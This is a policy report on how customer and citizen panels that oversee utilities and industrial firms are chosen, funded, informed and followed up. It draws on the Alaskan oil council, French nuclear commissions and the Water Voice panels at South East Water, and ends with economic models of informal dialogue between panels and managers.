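Unpaid seats favour people who can give their time without pay. In NACHC's 2023 survey, 54% of respondents had trouble finding people willing to make the commitment. HRSA's checklist allows most centres to use federal funds for expenses such as childcare, but to replace lost wages only for members whose family income is below $10,000 a year, or $7,000 for a single person. Someone who works full-time at the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour earns about $15,000 a year, too much to qualify. The rule almost certainly makes it harder to recruit the patients who are missing from the boards.

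The usual objection to paying members is that they may go easy on the firm to keep the money. This is a real danger if managers set the fee and can decide not to reappoint them. Managers have much less influence if the mandate fixes a flat, published fee in advance. The fee should cover the wages from a lost shift, but not be so large that members depend on it.

Term limits bring in new people and, as NACHC points out, provide a way to remove ineffective members without a quarrel. They also deprive the board of experience. Only 53% of respondents in NACHC's survey said their boards limit consecutive terms, compared with 76% of American non-profit boards generally. The most common limit is two or three terms of three years. Some patients in *Who represents me?* also brought up term limits, reasoning that a council represents people much as a government does.

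How long members should serve depends on how they were chosen. Members chosen by lot should serve for only a year or two, since they become less typical as they learn. For appointed members, a single term of three or four years is better than two short ones, because they then have no reason to please whoever would reappoint them. Elected members need the chance to stand again, or voters cannot reward or punish them. In each case, some members should leave every year so that the panel never has to start afresh. The German court also barred dismissing members early without an important reason, a protection that suits all three kinds of member.

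### Matching the method to the purpose

A sponsor should start with the panel's main task and choose the method whose usual failure would do that task the least harm.

If the panel is meant to tell managers what the service is like, its members should be chosen by lottery with quotas and paid a fee. Their inexperience matters little, because they are describing their own lives. If the panel has to check technical claims, a body outside the firm should appoint people with the right skills after open recruitment. These members do not need to resemble the average customer, because tasks such as working out whether a pump failed for lack of maintenance depend on expertise.

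Users should elect any panel that can commit them to a deal, such as higher bills in return for fewer power cuts, so that they can remove its members if they dislike the deal. If too few users would vote, a regulator should have to approve the deal instead, as in Scotland. Nomination suits disputes between organised groups, such as farmers and anglers who want different things from the same river. The panel's mandate should then limit the number of members with ties to the firm and require the list of nominating organisations to be reopened every few years.

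Many panels have more than one task. They can fill different seats in different ways, as NHS foundation trusts do with elected and appointed governors, but the mandate should specify which members were chosen for which task. Otherwise the firm can present an expert's approval as the opinion of its customers.

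## Securing money, staff and information

Most panels depend on the firm they oversee for both money and information. A manager who dislikes a panel's questions can cut its next budget or send figures too late for its meeting, without openly refusing anything. Recruiting honest and capable members doesn't solve this, because they can only ask about things they have heard of.

A panel needs both money and information, because neither is much use without the other. Suppose a 600-page investment plan arrives a week before a meeting. At 30 pages an hour, it takes 20 hours to read, or nearly three hours every evening. Few panellists with jobs will manage that, so access to the plan is of little use unless the panel can pay someone to read it. A panel that has the budget but can't see the plan has nothing to give its experts to examine.

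### Four ways to pay

Direct payment by the firm is the easiest funding to arrange, but also the easiest to withdraw. A firm can reduce the risk of withdrawal by paying into a fund that the panel controls, as BP did for its panel in Indonesia. Managers then can't veto a particular study, but they still decide whether to refill the fund.

Under a fixed levy, the amount a firm pays does not depend on how its panel behaves. If every company in an industry must pay £2 a year for each customer, none of them saves money by annoying or pleasing its panel. Water companies fund CCW through their licence fees. However, a levy needs the backing of a law or a regulator, and somebody has to set the rate, so the companies may lobby together to keep it low.

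A public body can pay instead, as CCW does for the Water Voice panels, but ministers can then abolish that body for reasons unrelated to the panel's work. In 2010 the British government announced that it would abolish Consumer Focus as part of a wider reduction in the number of public bodies. The organisation's Scottish arm helped to set up Scotland's Customer Forum the following year, but by 2014 Consumer Focus no longer existed.

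The remaining option is a long contract that the firm cannot change alone. It suits a firm with no regulator willing to impose a levy, but the firm has to agree to it. In the best-known example, an oil company in Alaska accepted such a contract after a disaster.

### The Prince William Sound council

In 1987 a few residents of Cordova, an Alaskan fishing town, asked the Alyeska Pipeline Service Company to form a citizens' group to advise it on the environment. Alyeska, which ran the oil terminal at nearby Valdez for its oil-company owners, refused. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil, which spread along more than 1,000 miles of coast. Alyeska's owners changed its management, and the new president, Jim Hermiller, invited local people to comment on a new spill plan.

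Patty Ginsburg, Scott Sterling and Sheila Gotteherer, all with the council that grew out of this group, told the story in a 1993 article. Steiner (1994), a marine adviser at the University of Alaska, attached it to his *Proposal to establish a nationwide network of Regional Citizen Advisory Councils*. In their account, Hermiller wanted local knowledge but also had a public relations problem, because people blamed Alyeska for tankers it did not own. The citizens insisted on independence, access to Alyeska's sites, guaranteed annual funds and a contract that would last as long as oil flowed through the pipeline. Alyeska agreed to all four in February 1990. Three years earlier it had refused much smaller demands, so the best time to negotiate a panel's funding is probably when the firm badly needs to regain trust.

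Congress then passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which required citizens' councils for Prince William Sound and Cook Inlet. The Act allowed the existing group to serve as the Prince William Sound council, on conditions that included its contract with Alyeska. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *Terminal and tanker oversight and monitoring*, the councils can only advise, and they can sue only to enforce contracts. Each year the Coast Guard checks that the Prince William Sound council still represents the region broadly and serves the Act's purposes.

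It is a stakeholder panel whose 19 member organisations include towns, Alaska Native groups, fishing associations and environmental groups. Each chooses one director, except the city of Valdez, which chooses two.

#### Money and experts

Alyeska promised the council, PWSRCAC, at least $2 million a year. According to its audited *Financial Statements* (1991), the council spent only $379,364 in 1990, 86% of it on administration. It could save the rest because it had to return unspent money only when the contract ended. The new organisation therefore did not have to find uses for $2 million before it had a programme.

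PWSRCAC's *Year in Review* (2025) puts Alyeska's funding of the council at about $4.37 million a year, an amount the two sides renegotiate every three years. American consumer prices were about two and a half times as high in 2025 as in 1990, so the council would need nearly $5 million to match its original budget. The guarantee loses value even faster if the minimum stays fixed in dollars, since $2 million in 2025 bought roughly what $800,000 had bought in 1990. A contract meant to last for decades should link the minimum to consumer prices.

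The contract denies Alyeska "any degree of control over the formation or operation of the corporation". The council employs 17 people and sets its own programme of work. Its staff and contractors test mussels and sediment for oil pollution, run weather buoys and watch spill drills. It also hires outside specialists, for example to review a federal air quality rule (PWSRCAC's *RFP 5057.21.01 Review of EPA Air Quality Rule*). PWSRCAC's *Long Range Planning* exempts certain continuing projects, including a $105,000 review of spill plans, from competing for money each year.

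#### What the council changed

Escort tugs are the achievement people mention most, but the council shares the credit. The state of Alaska ordered two escort vessels for every loaded tanker soon after the spill, and the council pressed for better ones. In the early 1990s it joined the industry and regulators in studying how to tow a disabled tanker, and later in a wider risk assessment. Five new tugs entered service in 1999 and 2000, including two tractor tugs, which can pull in any direction. The council also campaigned to keep double escorts once safer double-hulled tankers had replaced the old ones, and Congress made this a legal requirement in 2010.

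The council had less say over who ran the tugs. The contractor Crowley lost the work in 2016 after more than 25 years, and the council's director, Donna Schantz, warned that more than a contract was at stake, according to Alaska Public Media's *Plan to replace tanker escort in Prince William Sound raises concerns in Valdez* (2016).

Ginsburg and her co-authors claim a more direct success for the council. Earlier spill plans covered the area around the ship and the cleaning of beaches, but not how to stop escaping oil just before it reached the shore. The council pointed this out, and Alaska required tanker owners to have plans by June 1992 for stopping oil near the shore with local fishing boats.

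More recently, current and former Alyeska employees brought safety worries to the council, which commissioned a study of the terminal. The study, published in 2023, found unacceptable risks. According to the council, Alyeska then did substantial work on training, records and overdue maintenance, and hired an outside auditor. But it postponed a programme to reduce human error, citing a lack of staff and money. Employees are a valuable source for any panel because they can describe problems that managers have left out of the papers.

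The council's work on the storage tanks is an example of how slowly it can succeed. An asphalt liner beneath a layer of gravel is supposed to catch any oil that leaks from the tanks. Workers who removed gravel to inspect the liner found holes or cracks about 20% of the time. The council has raised the problem for two decades. Alaska's environment department nevertheless lets Alyeska plan for a smaller spill response because of the liner. In February 2025 the department gave Alyeska until July 2026 to begin inspecting the liner and until November 2028 to finish.

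The political scientist George Busenberg used the council to test a common belief that more money and technical help make citizen participation more effective. The council had more resources than any other in the research literature, but it had uneven success in getting its proposals adopted. Busenberg argued that political support mattered too. The case of the liner fits this argument, since more studies could not make the state act sooner. The council still needed its resources, because without them it could hardly have studied the liner at all.

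#### Complaints about the council

Alyeska's officials complained in the early years that the council aired disagreements in public before the two sides had tried to settle them. They also questioned whether the council's directors spoke for local people or pursued personal agendas. The council replied that its directors answered to the organisations that had appointed them and could replace them.

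Local supporters of openness had the opposite fear, that private talks would make the council look like "a lapdog rather than a watchdog". Ginsburg and her co-authors also admit that volunteers took on too much, delayed some major projects and burned out, while people in the region lost interest as time passed after the spill. The apathy was frustrating, but Ginsburg and her co-authors saw it as a reason to have a council that kept paying attention.

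The sharpest dispute was over how the council could spend Alyeska's money. The council hired an analyst, Richard Fineberg, for $25,000 to study the profits from Alaskan oil. Alyeska objected that the contract did not cover profits, though it accepted that the council could study them with other money. The council answered that Alyeska kept citing costs when it declined to do things, so someone should check whether it could afford them. It sued in May 2005, Nelson reported in *Prince William Sound RCAC sues Alyeska*. The council told its readers that oil companies could afford to protect the environment at any imaginable oil price.

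Alyeska had already won an arbitration in 2000, after the council used contract money to comment on the pipeline's spill plan. The arbitrators read the contract as covering only tankers and the terminal. So although Alyeska could not choose the council's directors or staff, it could still challenge the subjects they studied. A funding contract should say that the panel may examine any reason the firm gives for refusing a request, including cost.

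### French nuclear commissions

France gives local panels stronger rights to information but less money. Since 2006, the law has required every major civil nuclear site to have a local information commission. The president of the département's elected council (roughly, a county council) appoints the commission's members, who include local politicians, environmental groups, trade unions and people with relevant expertise. The operator may attend and speak but not vote.

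The operator and the nuclear regulator must give the commission the documents it needs, subject to legal protections for secrets. The commission can order its own expert studies, including studies of local people's health, and have samples taken around the site. It cannot close a reactor or refuse a licence. The commission at Fessenheim, near the German border, began using outside scientists well before the 2006 law. It asked a group of physicists critical of the industry to examine the reactors' ten-yearly inspections.

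The state and local authorities pay for the commissions, so the operator cannot cut their budgets. The 2006 law also allowed some commissions to receive part of a tax on nuclear installations, but their national federation has long complained that governments never put this provision into effect. Many commissions have very few staff for a very technical subject, and a legal right to see a reactor's safety file is useful mainly to those that can afford an engineer to read it.

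### Chemical companies' panels

American chemical companies set up and paid for their own community advisory panels under Responsible Care, a code the industry adopted after the Bhopal disaster. Each panel usually covered one plant or group of plants. Lynn and Chess (1994), in *Community advisory panels within the chemical industry*, counted more than 200 panels and described them as a way to repair lost trust. The panels' goals, membership and effects varied.

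SourceWatch's *Community Advisory Panels*, a critical account, quotes Peter Sandman, a consultant who helped persuade the industry to adopt the code, as saying that it aimed to build credibility partly by "sharing control with critics and neighbors". In *Working with Community Advisory Panels*, Sandman (1995) advised companies to give panels money and staff, let them set their agendas, admit critics and avoid asking for promises of confidentiality. This went further than many firms would like, but he argued that a company did not need another mouthpiece. His advice was about how to earn trust, and companies remained free to ignore it.

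In 2000 Frances Lynn, Busenberg and two colleagues published a survey whose title asked what the panels' impact had been. Research on the subject has relied heavily on community members' and company representatives' opinions of how effective their panels are. These opinions can reveal that everybody finds a panel pointless, but not what the plant would have done without it. It is easier to check whether a particular change happened. One panel persuaded all the local plants to send chemical tankers along a single route away from homes, according to BIC Magazine's *CAPs help communities understand what plants do, how they work*. The trade magazine had no reason to look for failures, but residents could see which route the tankers took.

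Some critics changed their minds after joining. A US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) case study of a similar panel at the electronics company Lucent describes a Clean Water Action campaigner who had expected a "dog-and-pony show" but came to believe that the company was being honest. She may have been right, but she was relying largely on what the company chose to discuss.

The industry's national association also had a panel, made up mostly of academics. The panel claimed to have helped convince the industry to let outsiders check companies' management systems, according to a farewell statement in The Online Gadfly. It had no equivalent of Alyeska's promise to pay for as long as the oil flowed. Ernest Partridge, a former member, recalled that the association's enthusiasm had begun "to wear thin", Rampton reports, and the association disbanded the panel.

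### Getting the facts

A general right to "relevant information" lets the firm decide what is relevant. A safer rule lists the documents that managers must supply without being asked. The list below would suit a utility, and the deadlines are only suggestions.

| Document | When it is due | What it lets the panel check |
|---|---|---|
| Log of failures and near misses | Monthly | Whether small faults are becoming more common |
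| Complaints, with the underlying data | Quarterly | Whether a good average hides one badly served town |
| Overdue maintenance and its budget | Twice a year | Whether managers are postponing promised repairs |
| Regulators' letters and the firm's replies | Within ten days | Whether the firm gives everyone the same account |
| Options the firm rejected, with costs | With each draft plan | Whether a cheaper or safer choice existed |

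The panel also needs time to read the firm's papers. Two weeks is reasonable for ordinary papers, but major plans need months. Postponing a discussion because papers arrived late rewards a firm that wants delay, so the chair should be able to choose between postponing the item and questioning the managers anyway, while recording that the papers were late.

Comparison data help panel members judge a company's answers. Suppose one company says it restores supply in four hours on average, while its neighbour says six. If the first starts counting when an engineer finds the fault and the second when a customer first calls, the second may actually restore supply sooner. The panel should therefore get definitions along with the figures. A regulator can collect both from every firm, which also prevents companies from forbidding their panels to compare notes. Where no similar firm exists, the panel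 can at least compare this year's figures with those from the previous five years.

#### What can stay secret

Congress modelled the Alaskan councils partly on arrangements at Sullom Voe, an oil terminal in the Shetland Islands. As Ginsburg and her co-authors described it in 1993, the terminal's environmental advisory group met in private, and its advice stayed confidential unless the elected Shetland Islands Council chose to publish it. Supporters said this encouraged frank discussion. But the Shetland council also ran the harbour and owned half of the association that managed the terminal, so the 32 oil companies that owned the other half had good reason to take private advice seriously. The Alaskan council overseeing Alyeska had no such power, and if it had worked in secret, Alyeska could have ignored it with little consequence.

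A panel that can only advise should therefore keep as much as possible in the open. Some secrets are real, such as the weak points in a plant's security or a customer's medical details. Three levels of access should cover most cases:

- Anyone may see the document, unless the firm gives a specific reason against it.
- Members may read it and question managers about it in private, but may not publish it before a stated date.
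- Only the panel's technical staff may inspect it, on the firm's premises, and they tell members what they concluded.

The last level resembles the access meant for embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside AI developers. Panels should rarely use it, because members then have to trust their staff's summary. For each restricted document, the firm should state what harm publication would do and when the restriction will end, not just stamp the cover. Alyeska (2025), for example, marked slides listing routine training exercises as a "Protected Document", yet the citizens' council has them on its public website.

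#### Staff who answer to the panel

The panel should hire its technical staff, set their tasks and decide whether to renew their contracts. An engineer on loan from the firm may know the plant better than anyone, but will hesitate to embarrass colleagues they will later rejoin. A small panel can share an independent engineer with other panels, or hire one for a few days when it receives a difficult document.

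If each side hires its own experts, they may contradict each other. In a 1999 study, Busenberg compared two disputes in Valdez. One concerned benzene, a toxic chemical that escaped into the town's air as tankers loaded. Alyeska and the council relied on separate experts, who disagreed about how much of the pollution came from the terminal. The other dispute concerned tanker safety. The council, the shipping companies and government agencies jointly oversaw one team of researchers, and found it much easier to agree on the facts. So when both sides accept that a question needs an answer, they should choose the researchers together and share the data. The panel still needs its own expert to notice if the question is badly framed.

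#### Settling disputes over secrecy

Alyeska's contract with the council allows disputes to go to either private arbitration or state court. In 2005 the council chose court because it wanted a public hearing. The council may spend Alyeska's money on disputes about the contract, but not on other lawsuits against the company. This is a sensible compromise, because rights are of little use to a panel that cannot afford to enforce them, but few firms would agree to fund every lawsuit against themselves.

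Most disputes over a document need a faster process. The mandate could name an outside adjudicator, such as a retired judge, who reads the document in private and decides within ten working days. The firm should pay the fee whoever wins, and if it fails to respond, the panel should get the document. The adjudicator should also publish a short reason for each decision, without revealing confidential material, so that outsiders can see whether the firm keeps losing.

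### Signs that a panel is short of information

Managers can give a panel hundreds of pages and still tell it very little. Late papers are the easiest sign of this to count, and some of the water groups saw plans too late or in pieces. Another sign is a presentation that gives averages and charts without the underlying data. If managers dispute the panel's figures, they should supply their own. In 2025 the Alaskan council estimated that damaged tank vents had released between 79 and 193 tons of pollutants in early 2022. Alyeska disagreed but, according to the council, did not specify what was wrong. The council said it would reconsider if Alyeska sent more information.

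The panel should look just as carefully at who proposes the subjects on its agenda. If managers proposed nine of the last ten, it may be hearing only about matters the firm is ready to answer questions on. It should also worry if it regularly learns of failures from newspapers or employees before managers mention them.

Every quarter, a panel can publish how many papers arrived on time, how many requests the firm answered in full, and who proposed each agenda item. If the firm answered 18 of 20 requests in the spring and nine of 20 in the autumn, the chair can ask the board why the number fell. The panel should also list each refusal, because the two requests that went unanswered in the spring may have been the most important.

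## Running the meetings and following up

Good papers and independent staff are only useful if the panel uses them to question managers, get promises from them and check later whether they kept those promises. CCW has published a timetable for doing this with its Water Voice panels. South East Water's panel has given the timetable its hardest test, with three sessions between February and June 2026.

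### One cycle of Water Voice

Taylor McKenzie Research, a market research agency, recruits about 50 customers for each panel and sends them two surveys a month. One repeats the same questions to track trust and satisfaction, and the other covers a new subject each time, such as drought. Each survey takes about 12 minutes and earns the member £5, according to CCW, so surveying 800 people for a year costs about £96,000 in thank-you payments alone.

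The surveys also help members choose what to raise with the company. CCW sets the following timetable, counted in working days from the session.

| Step | Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Over two monthly surveys | Members rank the issues they have raised, then confirm the ranking |
| Briefing | Before the session | Members spend two hours online drafting questions, without the company |
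| Notice | One week before | CCW sends the company the main themes |
| Session | Twice a year, or after a serious incident | Members question at least one senior executive |
| Transcript | Day 5 | CCW publishes what everyone said, without members' names |
| Summary | Day 10 | CCW lists the agreed actions and anything still in dispute |
| Draft action plan | Day 25 | The company sends CCW its replies |
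| Publication | Day 28 | The company and CCW publish the plan |
| Review | About six months after the session | Members ask what the company has done |

Keeping the company out of the briefing lets members admit what they don't understand without the people they are about to question hearing it. Telling the company the themes a week ahead gives managers time to rehearse, but also time to find the right engineer to answer questions. This is worth doing as long as members don't share their follow-up questions in advance.

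About 12 of the 50 members take part in each session. CCW says the agency's panel manager picks people of different ages and incomes, including three who view the company favourably, three who view it unfavourably and three who are neutral. The manager also includes anyone who has shown a keen interest. Keen members will probably prepare well, but they make the group less typical.

A CCW board member chairs the session, and a facilitator from the agency runs the discussion. After each question, the facilitator asks whether the company's proposed actions are good enough, and members who would rather not speak can answer in a live poll. Other panels should copy this step, because a chair can easily mistake members' politeness for agreement.

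The ranking can put a serious problem too low if it affects few members. For example, a town that loses its water for a week may be home to only a few of the 50 members, and the rest may care more about their bills. Emergency sessions partly solve this, but a panel could also reserve one question at every regular session for the most serious problem, however few people it affects.

### The first emergency session

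The Pembury treatment works, which supplies Tunbridge Wells, failed in late November 2025. About 24,000 customers were affected, according to CCW's *Water Voice Ad Hoc Accountability Session summary report* (2026). Some had no water for five days and had to boil their water for nine. CCW invited 12 panel members who lived in or near the town, and seven attended the session on 2 February. Some had kept their own supply but had relatives who lost theirs, or worried that they would be next.

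The members asked how the company would make its messages consistent and win back trust. They also asked why its account of the failure differed from that of the Drinking Water Inspectorate, which regulates water quality. Finally, they asked where the next such failure would happen and what the company was doing about it.

CCW turned the discussion into a list of 25 actions. At the meeting, managers promised to install more monitoring equipment, keep spare parts at selected sites, and commission a review whose recommendations they would carry out within three months. They also confirmed that customers would get compensation, which the law already required. They offered nothing specific on the traffic jams around bottled-water stations. CCW recorded that gap and wrote down the answer members would have liked on each subject, so the company's written replies can be checked against those answers.

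CCW's *Water Voice Ad Hoc Accountability Session Action plan response* (2026), published on 11 March, contains the company's uneven replies. Managers had arranged new shift patterns for repair crews and were increasing stocks of critical parts. They planned a workshop in May to decide when to start delivering water to vulnerable customers. But when members asked how a new app would work during an outage, the company mostly described its existing text-message service. It had also promised more monitoring equipment, but now offered a review of existing monitoring instead.

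One panellist had objected to a non-executive director leading the review and wanted one of the big accounting firms instead. The company kept the director in charge but appointed outside experts to do the work. This was at most a partial concession, since the board would still oversee an inquiry that might criticise it.

It is also unclear how much the panel's approval of the plan meant. CCW announced in February that the panel would have to approve the plan before publication, and later said that the company had agreed it with the panel. But the procedure in the session papers is a short survey after publication, which asks members whether the plan reflects the discussion and goes far enough. A survey at that stage cannot stop a weak plan. If approval is meant to give the panel real power, members should vote on the draft between days 25 and 28, and CCW should publish the result with any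 objections.

### What the company delivered

South East Water reported its progress at the panel's regular session on 15 April. CCW's summary mentions a presentation and a short discussion but does not list which of the 25 actions were complete. The members had chosen bills and executive pay as their main subjects that evening.

Customers around Kent had supply problems again in May, during a period of extreme heat. The panel held a second emergency session on 30 June, and the resulting plan came out on 7 August in CCW's *Action Plan response* (2026). Comparing the two emergency plans gives some idea of what happened to the February promises. The table sets out five of those promises as a challenge log, which is a published record of each point a panel raised, the firm's answer and what changed.

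| Members' challenge | Company's answer in March | Position in August |
|---|---|---|
| Reach customers who are offline | Letters, calls and visits, with new partnerships to follow | Partly kept: 32,569 customers without online accounts were due letters by post about the May outages |
| Decide which leader will speak in an outage | Update procedures "as appropriate" after reviews | Open: the plan names no person or role |
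| Explain the disagreement with the Inspectorate | Respond once the Inspectorate has reported | Open: the plan does not cover it |
| Watch the treatment process more closely | Review existing monitoring | Open: the plan includes no new monitors |
| Prevent the next failure | Consider batteries at key sites, among other measures | Slipped: a timetable for batteries is due within 12 months |

An open entry means that neither plan contains the evidence needed to close it, though the company may still have acted. The third entry should have been easy to close, because the Inspectorate published its conclusion on 14 April (Drinking Water Inspectorate, *South East Water, Tunbridge Wells investigation conclusion*, 2026).

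The batteries matter most to customers. In March, the company said it was looking at batteries to protect key sites from brief power failures, and gave a timescale of three months. A power problem lasting four to five hours seems to have contributed to the May outages. By August, the company was promising only to publish targets and a timetable within a year.

Only 13 of the 32 numbered actions in the August plan include a deadline for something new. The other 19 mostly describe work the company had already done or would continue to do, such as promoting its text alerts and visiting schools. Members had asked which work the company was treating as urgent and what it would delay to make room. The company promised to tell them its immediate priorities within 12 months.

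The plan also took 28 working days, even though CCW had promised a different process for emergencies in its terms of reference. Customers who had asked in June how the company would get through the rest of the summer had to wait until August for a written answer. An emergency session should produce a one-page list of immediate steps within a week, and the full plan can follow.

### What others forced

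The biggest changes at South East Water in 2026 were in its leadership, and the panel had little visible part in them. On 1 May the House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (EFRA) Committee declared that it had no confidence in the chief executive or the board. The committee's *MPs have no confidence in South East Water's leadership* describes a "culture of unaccountability". The chairman, Chris Train, resigned the same day, according to Manx Radio's *South East Water chairman resigns after scathing report*, and the chief executive, David Hinton, resigned within about a week. The panel had asked for leaders to be more visible in a crisis but had not asked them to resign.

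The panel may have had some indirect influence. According to CCW, its chief executive gave evidence to the committee in April, including research on how customers had experienced the outage. If that research drew on panel members' accounts, the panel helped to inform the MPs. But the committee held its own hearings, and the Inspectorate had already told Parliament that the failure should not have been a surprise.

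Ofwat was probably behind most of the new commitments in August too. Eight of the 13 actions with new deadlines are in, or will be reported through, an improvement plan that Ofwat had required as part of its enforcement action. A ninth, free water butts for customers in affected areas, comes from a compensation package agreed with Ofwat. The panel can most plausibly claim credit for three of the remaining four, which are useful but don't prevent outages: a public review of the May failure, a plain-English explanation of why a power problem lasting a few hours can affect so many customers, and new research into how customers want to hear about outages.

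In a statement that Megaproject republished, the company said it would carry out the proposals in CCW's plan in full "as part of the changes it is already making". The panel may still have mattered, because a firm has some reason to claim that it was going to act anyway. A log should therefore record who else was asking for each change, and when.

### Results from all 16 panels

All the panels were due to hold their first regular sessions in spring 2026. South East Water's session produced modest gains. Members asked how much customer satisfaction counted towards executives' bonuses, and one asked whether there was a minimum score below which nobody got a bonus. In May, the company referred them to several passages of its annual report, including page 183, and promised one-page summaries by the end of September. The summaries will help customers who could not find the information before,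 but the bonus rules will stay the same.

CCW sent its first six-monthly report on the panels to the British and Welsh governments in July. It covers November 2025 to April 2026, so it leaves out the May outages and the autumn sessions. Members complained mainly about value for money and pollution. In April, 76% thought protecting the environment should be a top priority, but only 22% thought enough was being done. Many did not know about the register that gives vulnerable customers extra help.

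These complaints were mostly familiar. CCW says in its annual customer survey, *Water Matters 2026* (2026), that members' concerns about communication and billing matched the survey's findings. This suggests that the panels understand what customers want. But it also means that they have not yet discovered much that a survey would miss, so their value has to come from the answers they get.

The report's summary highlights the measures that improved, such as the share of members satisfied with value for money, which rose from 40% to 44%. A later table shows that the share who found their company responsive fell from 29% to 25%, and that the share who rated its communication as fair or good stayed at 34%. These two measures are closer to what the sessions are meant to change. Among about 800 people, a four-point change in either direction could be chance, so CCW should treat the rise and the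 drop alike.

Attendance figures also need careful reading. CCW reports survey completion rates of up to 99%, but by April the agency had signed up 956 people to keep about 790 active. Replacing members who leave is normal, and retention has been good, but the scheme's satisfaction scores leave out people who lost interest in it.

The autumn 2026 sessions were planned as the first full test of the procedure. Companies' annual performance figures come out in July, so members could compare managers' answers with the results. Several of South East Water's promises were also due by then, including the summary on bonuses and the explanation of how the network works.

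### Why satisfaction is weak evidence

CCW has set targets for how members should feel after a session. At least 80% should say that:

- the panel asked the right questions;
- the company gave a substantive response;
- they felt well supported beforehand;
- the action plan would lead to measurable outcomes;
- the company was acting on what they said.

The first three are reasonable tests of how well CCW and the agency ran the meeting. The last two are supposed to measure influence, but members have to answer them just after the plan appears. In March 2026 a member could reasonably have believed that South East Water would soon install batteries. Her answer would have counted as a success, but the supply failed again two months later.

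People may also enjoy a session that changes nothing. In its July report, CCW quotes a member who "felt grateful to use my small voice against a huge company". CCW describes the feedback from 155 members as very positive, and says that most of the doubts came from people who did not trust their company to act. Many of the other members may have been rating the session itself rather than its influence on the company.

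Very few people take part at each company. With seven participants, as in February, six have to agree for the session to pass the 80% test, and if one of those six changes her mind, it fails. The agency that chooses the members and runs the sessions also collects their feedback, and it has an obvious interest in a good result. A separate organisation should collect the feedback and ask the same people again a year later.

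A satisfaction target can reward the wrong behaviour, because a facilitator can raise the score by steering members towards requests the company will readily grant. A panel that spends a year pressing for something expensive may end up frustrated but do customers more good.

### Better measures

For each action, CCW already asks companies to record a reference number, the date members raised it, the company's response, a deadline, the outcome and a closing date. That covers most of what a challenge log needs, but three more columns would make the record much harder for a company to manipulate. The first would show whether the action is new or something the company already does. The second would list anyone else who had asked for it, such as a regulator or MPs. The third would give the panel's own verdict on whether to close the action, because a company judging its own promises is likely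 to conclude that it has kept most of them.

The **share of promises kept** is then easy to calculate, but only new promises should count. If South East Water continues all 19 existing activities in its August plan and completes four of the 13 new ones, it could claim to have kept 23 of 32 promises, or 72%. Counting only new promises, the share would be four of 13, or 31%. Promises also differ in importance, so the panel should choose the three that matter most to customers before the deadlines and report on those separately.

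Some promises lead to results that customers would notice. At Pembury, the company made at least six revisions to its estimate of when the water would return. If its communications have improved, it should revise its estimates less often in the next outage of a similar size. Counting the revisions would take little effort and give better evidence than asking seven people whether they felt listened to.

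Working out what would have happened without the panel is harder. CCW launched all 16 panels at about the same time, so it has no companies without a panel for comparison. It could have randomly chosen eight companies to start in 2025 and started the other eight a year later. Even then, with only eight companies in each group, it could have detected only large effects.

CCW can still compare subjects within a company. Suppose a panel takes up billing, and billing complaints fall by 20% over the next year while complaints about everything else fall by 15%. The panel might then deserve credit for about five of the 20 points. Even that could overstate its effect, because panels tend to choose whatever is going worst, and unusually bad results often improve without help. When two issues rank almost equally, the panel could draw lots to decide which to raise and use the other as the comparison.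 One such comparison would prove little, but 16 panels drawing lots twice a year would produce 32.

### The move to a Water Watchdog

In November 2026 the government decided to turn CCW into a new body, the Water Watchdog. This matters to the panels because CCW pays for them, chairs their sessions and follows up with the companies afterwards. The 2025 Act requires companies to involve consumers but does not require these panels. The decision came just as the panels' first 12-month term was ending and CCW's terms of reference were due for review.

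The greatest risk is that companies' promises are forgotten during the move to the new body. Some of South East Water's deadlines run until August 2027, and the company will have little reason to mention them if nobody at the new body asks. A new regulator is also due to absorb Ofwat, which enforces the duty to involve consumers, so the people who follow up promises and those who can punish a company for ignoring its customers could be changing jobs at the same time.

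The new body's founding rules could also address the panels' weak points by guaranteeing them a budget, letting members vote on draft action plans, and requiring the regulator to respond when a company misses a deadline it agreed with its panel. Without such rules, the panels could remain as dependent on goodwill under the new body as they were before. Before the handover, CCW should publish every unfinished action from all 16 companies, with its deadline and the name of the person who will take it over.

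## Whether sustained informal dialogue changes what managers do

South East Water's panel can ask every six months for batteries at the company's key sites, but it cannot order the company to install them. Supporters of panels often argue that repeated conversation between a panel and managers, if it goes on for long enough, narrows the gap between what managers do and what the people affected want, even with no vote, order or penalty behind it. Firms tend to like such informal dialogue because it takes no authority away from them.

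Some critics of American companies thought better of them after joining their community panels, but this doesn't show that the dialogue changed what managers did.

### Reasons to expect an effect

Managers may neglect customers' needs out of ignorance rather than unwillingness. An engineer who schedules repairs for weekday mornings may never have thought about customers who lose a day's pay waiting at home, and he can move some visits to the evening once somebody tells him. He could learn this from a survey too, but panel members can also tell him which of two imperfect solutions they prefer.

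Conversation can also help managers who already want to change something. Becht, Franks and colleagues (2008), in *Returns to Shareholder Activism*, studied a British fund's private talks with the companies it invested in. They suggest that an outsider's request may break a deadlock, for instance when a chief executive wants to restructure the business and the chairman objects.

People generally disclose more to those they trust, and Indepen included candid conversation in its checklist for the water industry's challenge groups. A long relationship with a panel may also benefit a manager. If the panel believes him when he says a repair must wait, he avoids a public argument, and he loses that benefit if he misleads them.

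### Reasons to doubt it

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send and bind nobody. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information such messages can convey when the sender and receiver want different things.

Suppose a repair will take anything from 0 to 100 days, with every length equally likely, and only the manager knows how long. He wants the panel to expect five days more than the truth, to give himself some slack. If he named an exact figure, the panel would subtract five days, so he would add ten, and soon the figure would mean nothing. He can still be believed if he is vague. The most he can credibly tell them is whether the repair will take less than about 13 days, between 13 and 47, or more than 47. If he wanted the panel to expect 25 days too many, they could learn nothing from what he said. More meetings help only if members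 can check later whether he told them the truth.

Familiarity is the other danger, because panellists who come to sympathise with managers may start to ask for less.

### The friendly-board model

Adams and Ferreira (2005), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, explain why a monitor who monitors less may learn more. They study a company board that both advises and monitors the chief executive. The directors have useful expertise but cannot apply it until he tells them which options are open to the firm. Once they know, they may give him better advice, which he wants, but they may also take the decision out of his hands. A more independent board is more willing to overrule him, so he may tell it less.

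In simplified notation, he tells the board what he knows when

A + p × (m − b) ≥ 0

Here *A* is what better advice is worth to him, and *p* is the extra chance that the board takes over the decision because he told it the facts. If it does, he loses *b*, the value he puts on being in charge, but gains *m*, because the board decides knowing those facts.

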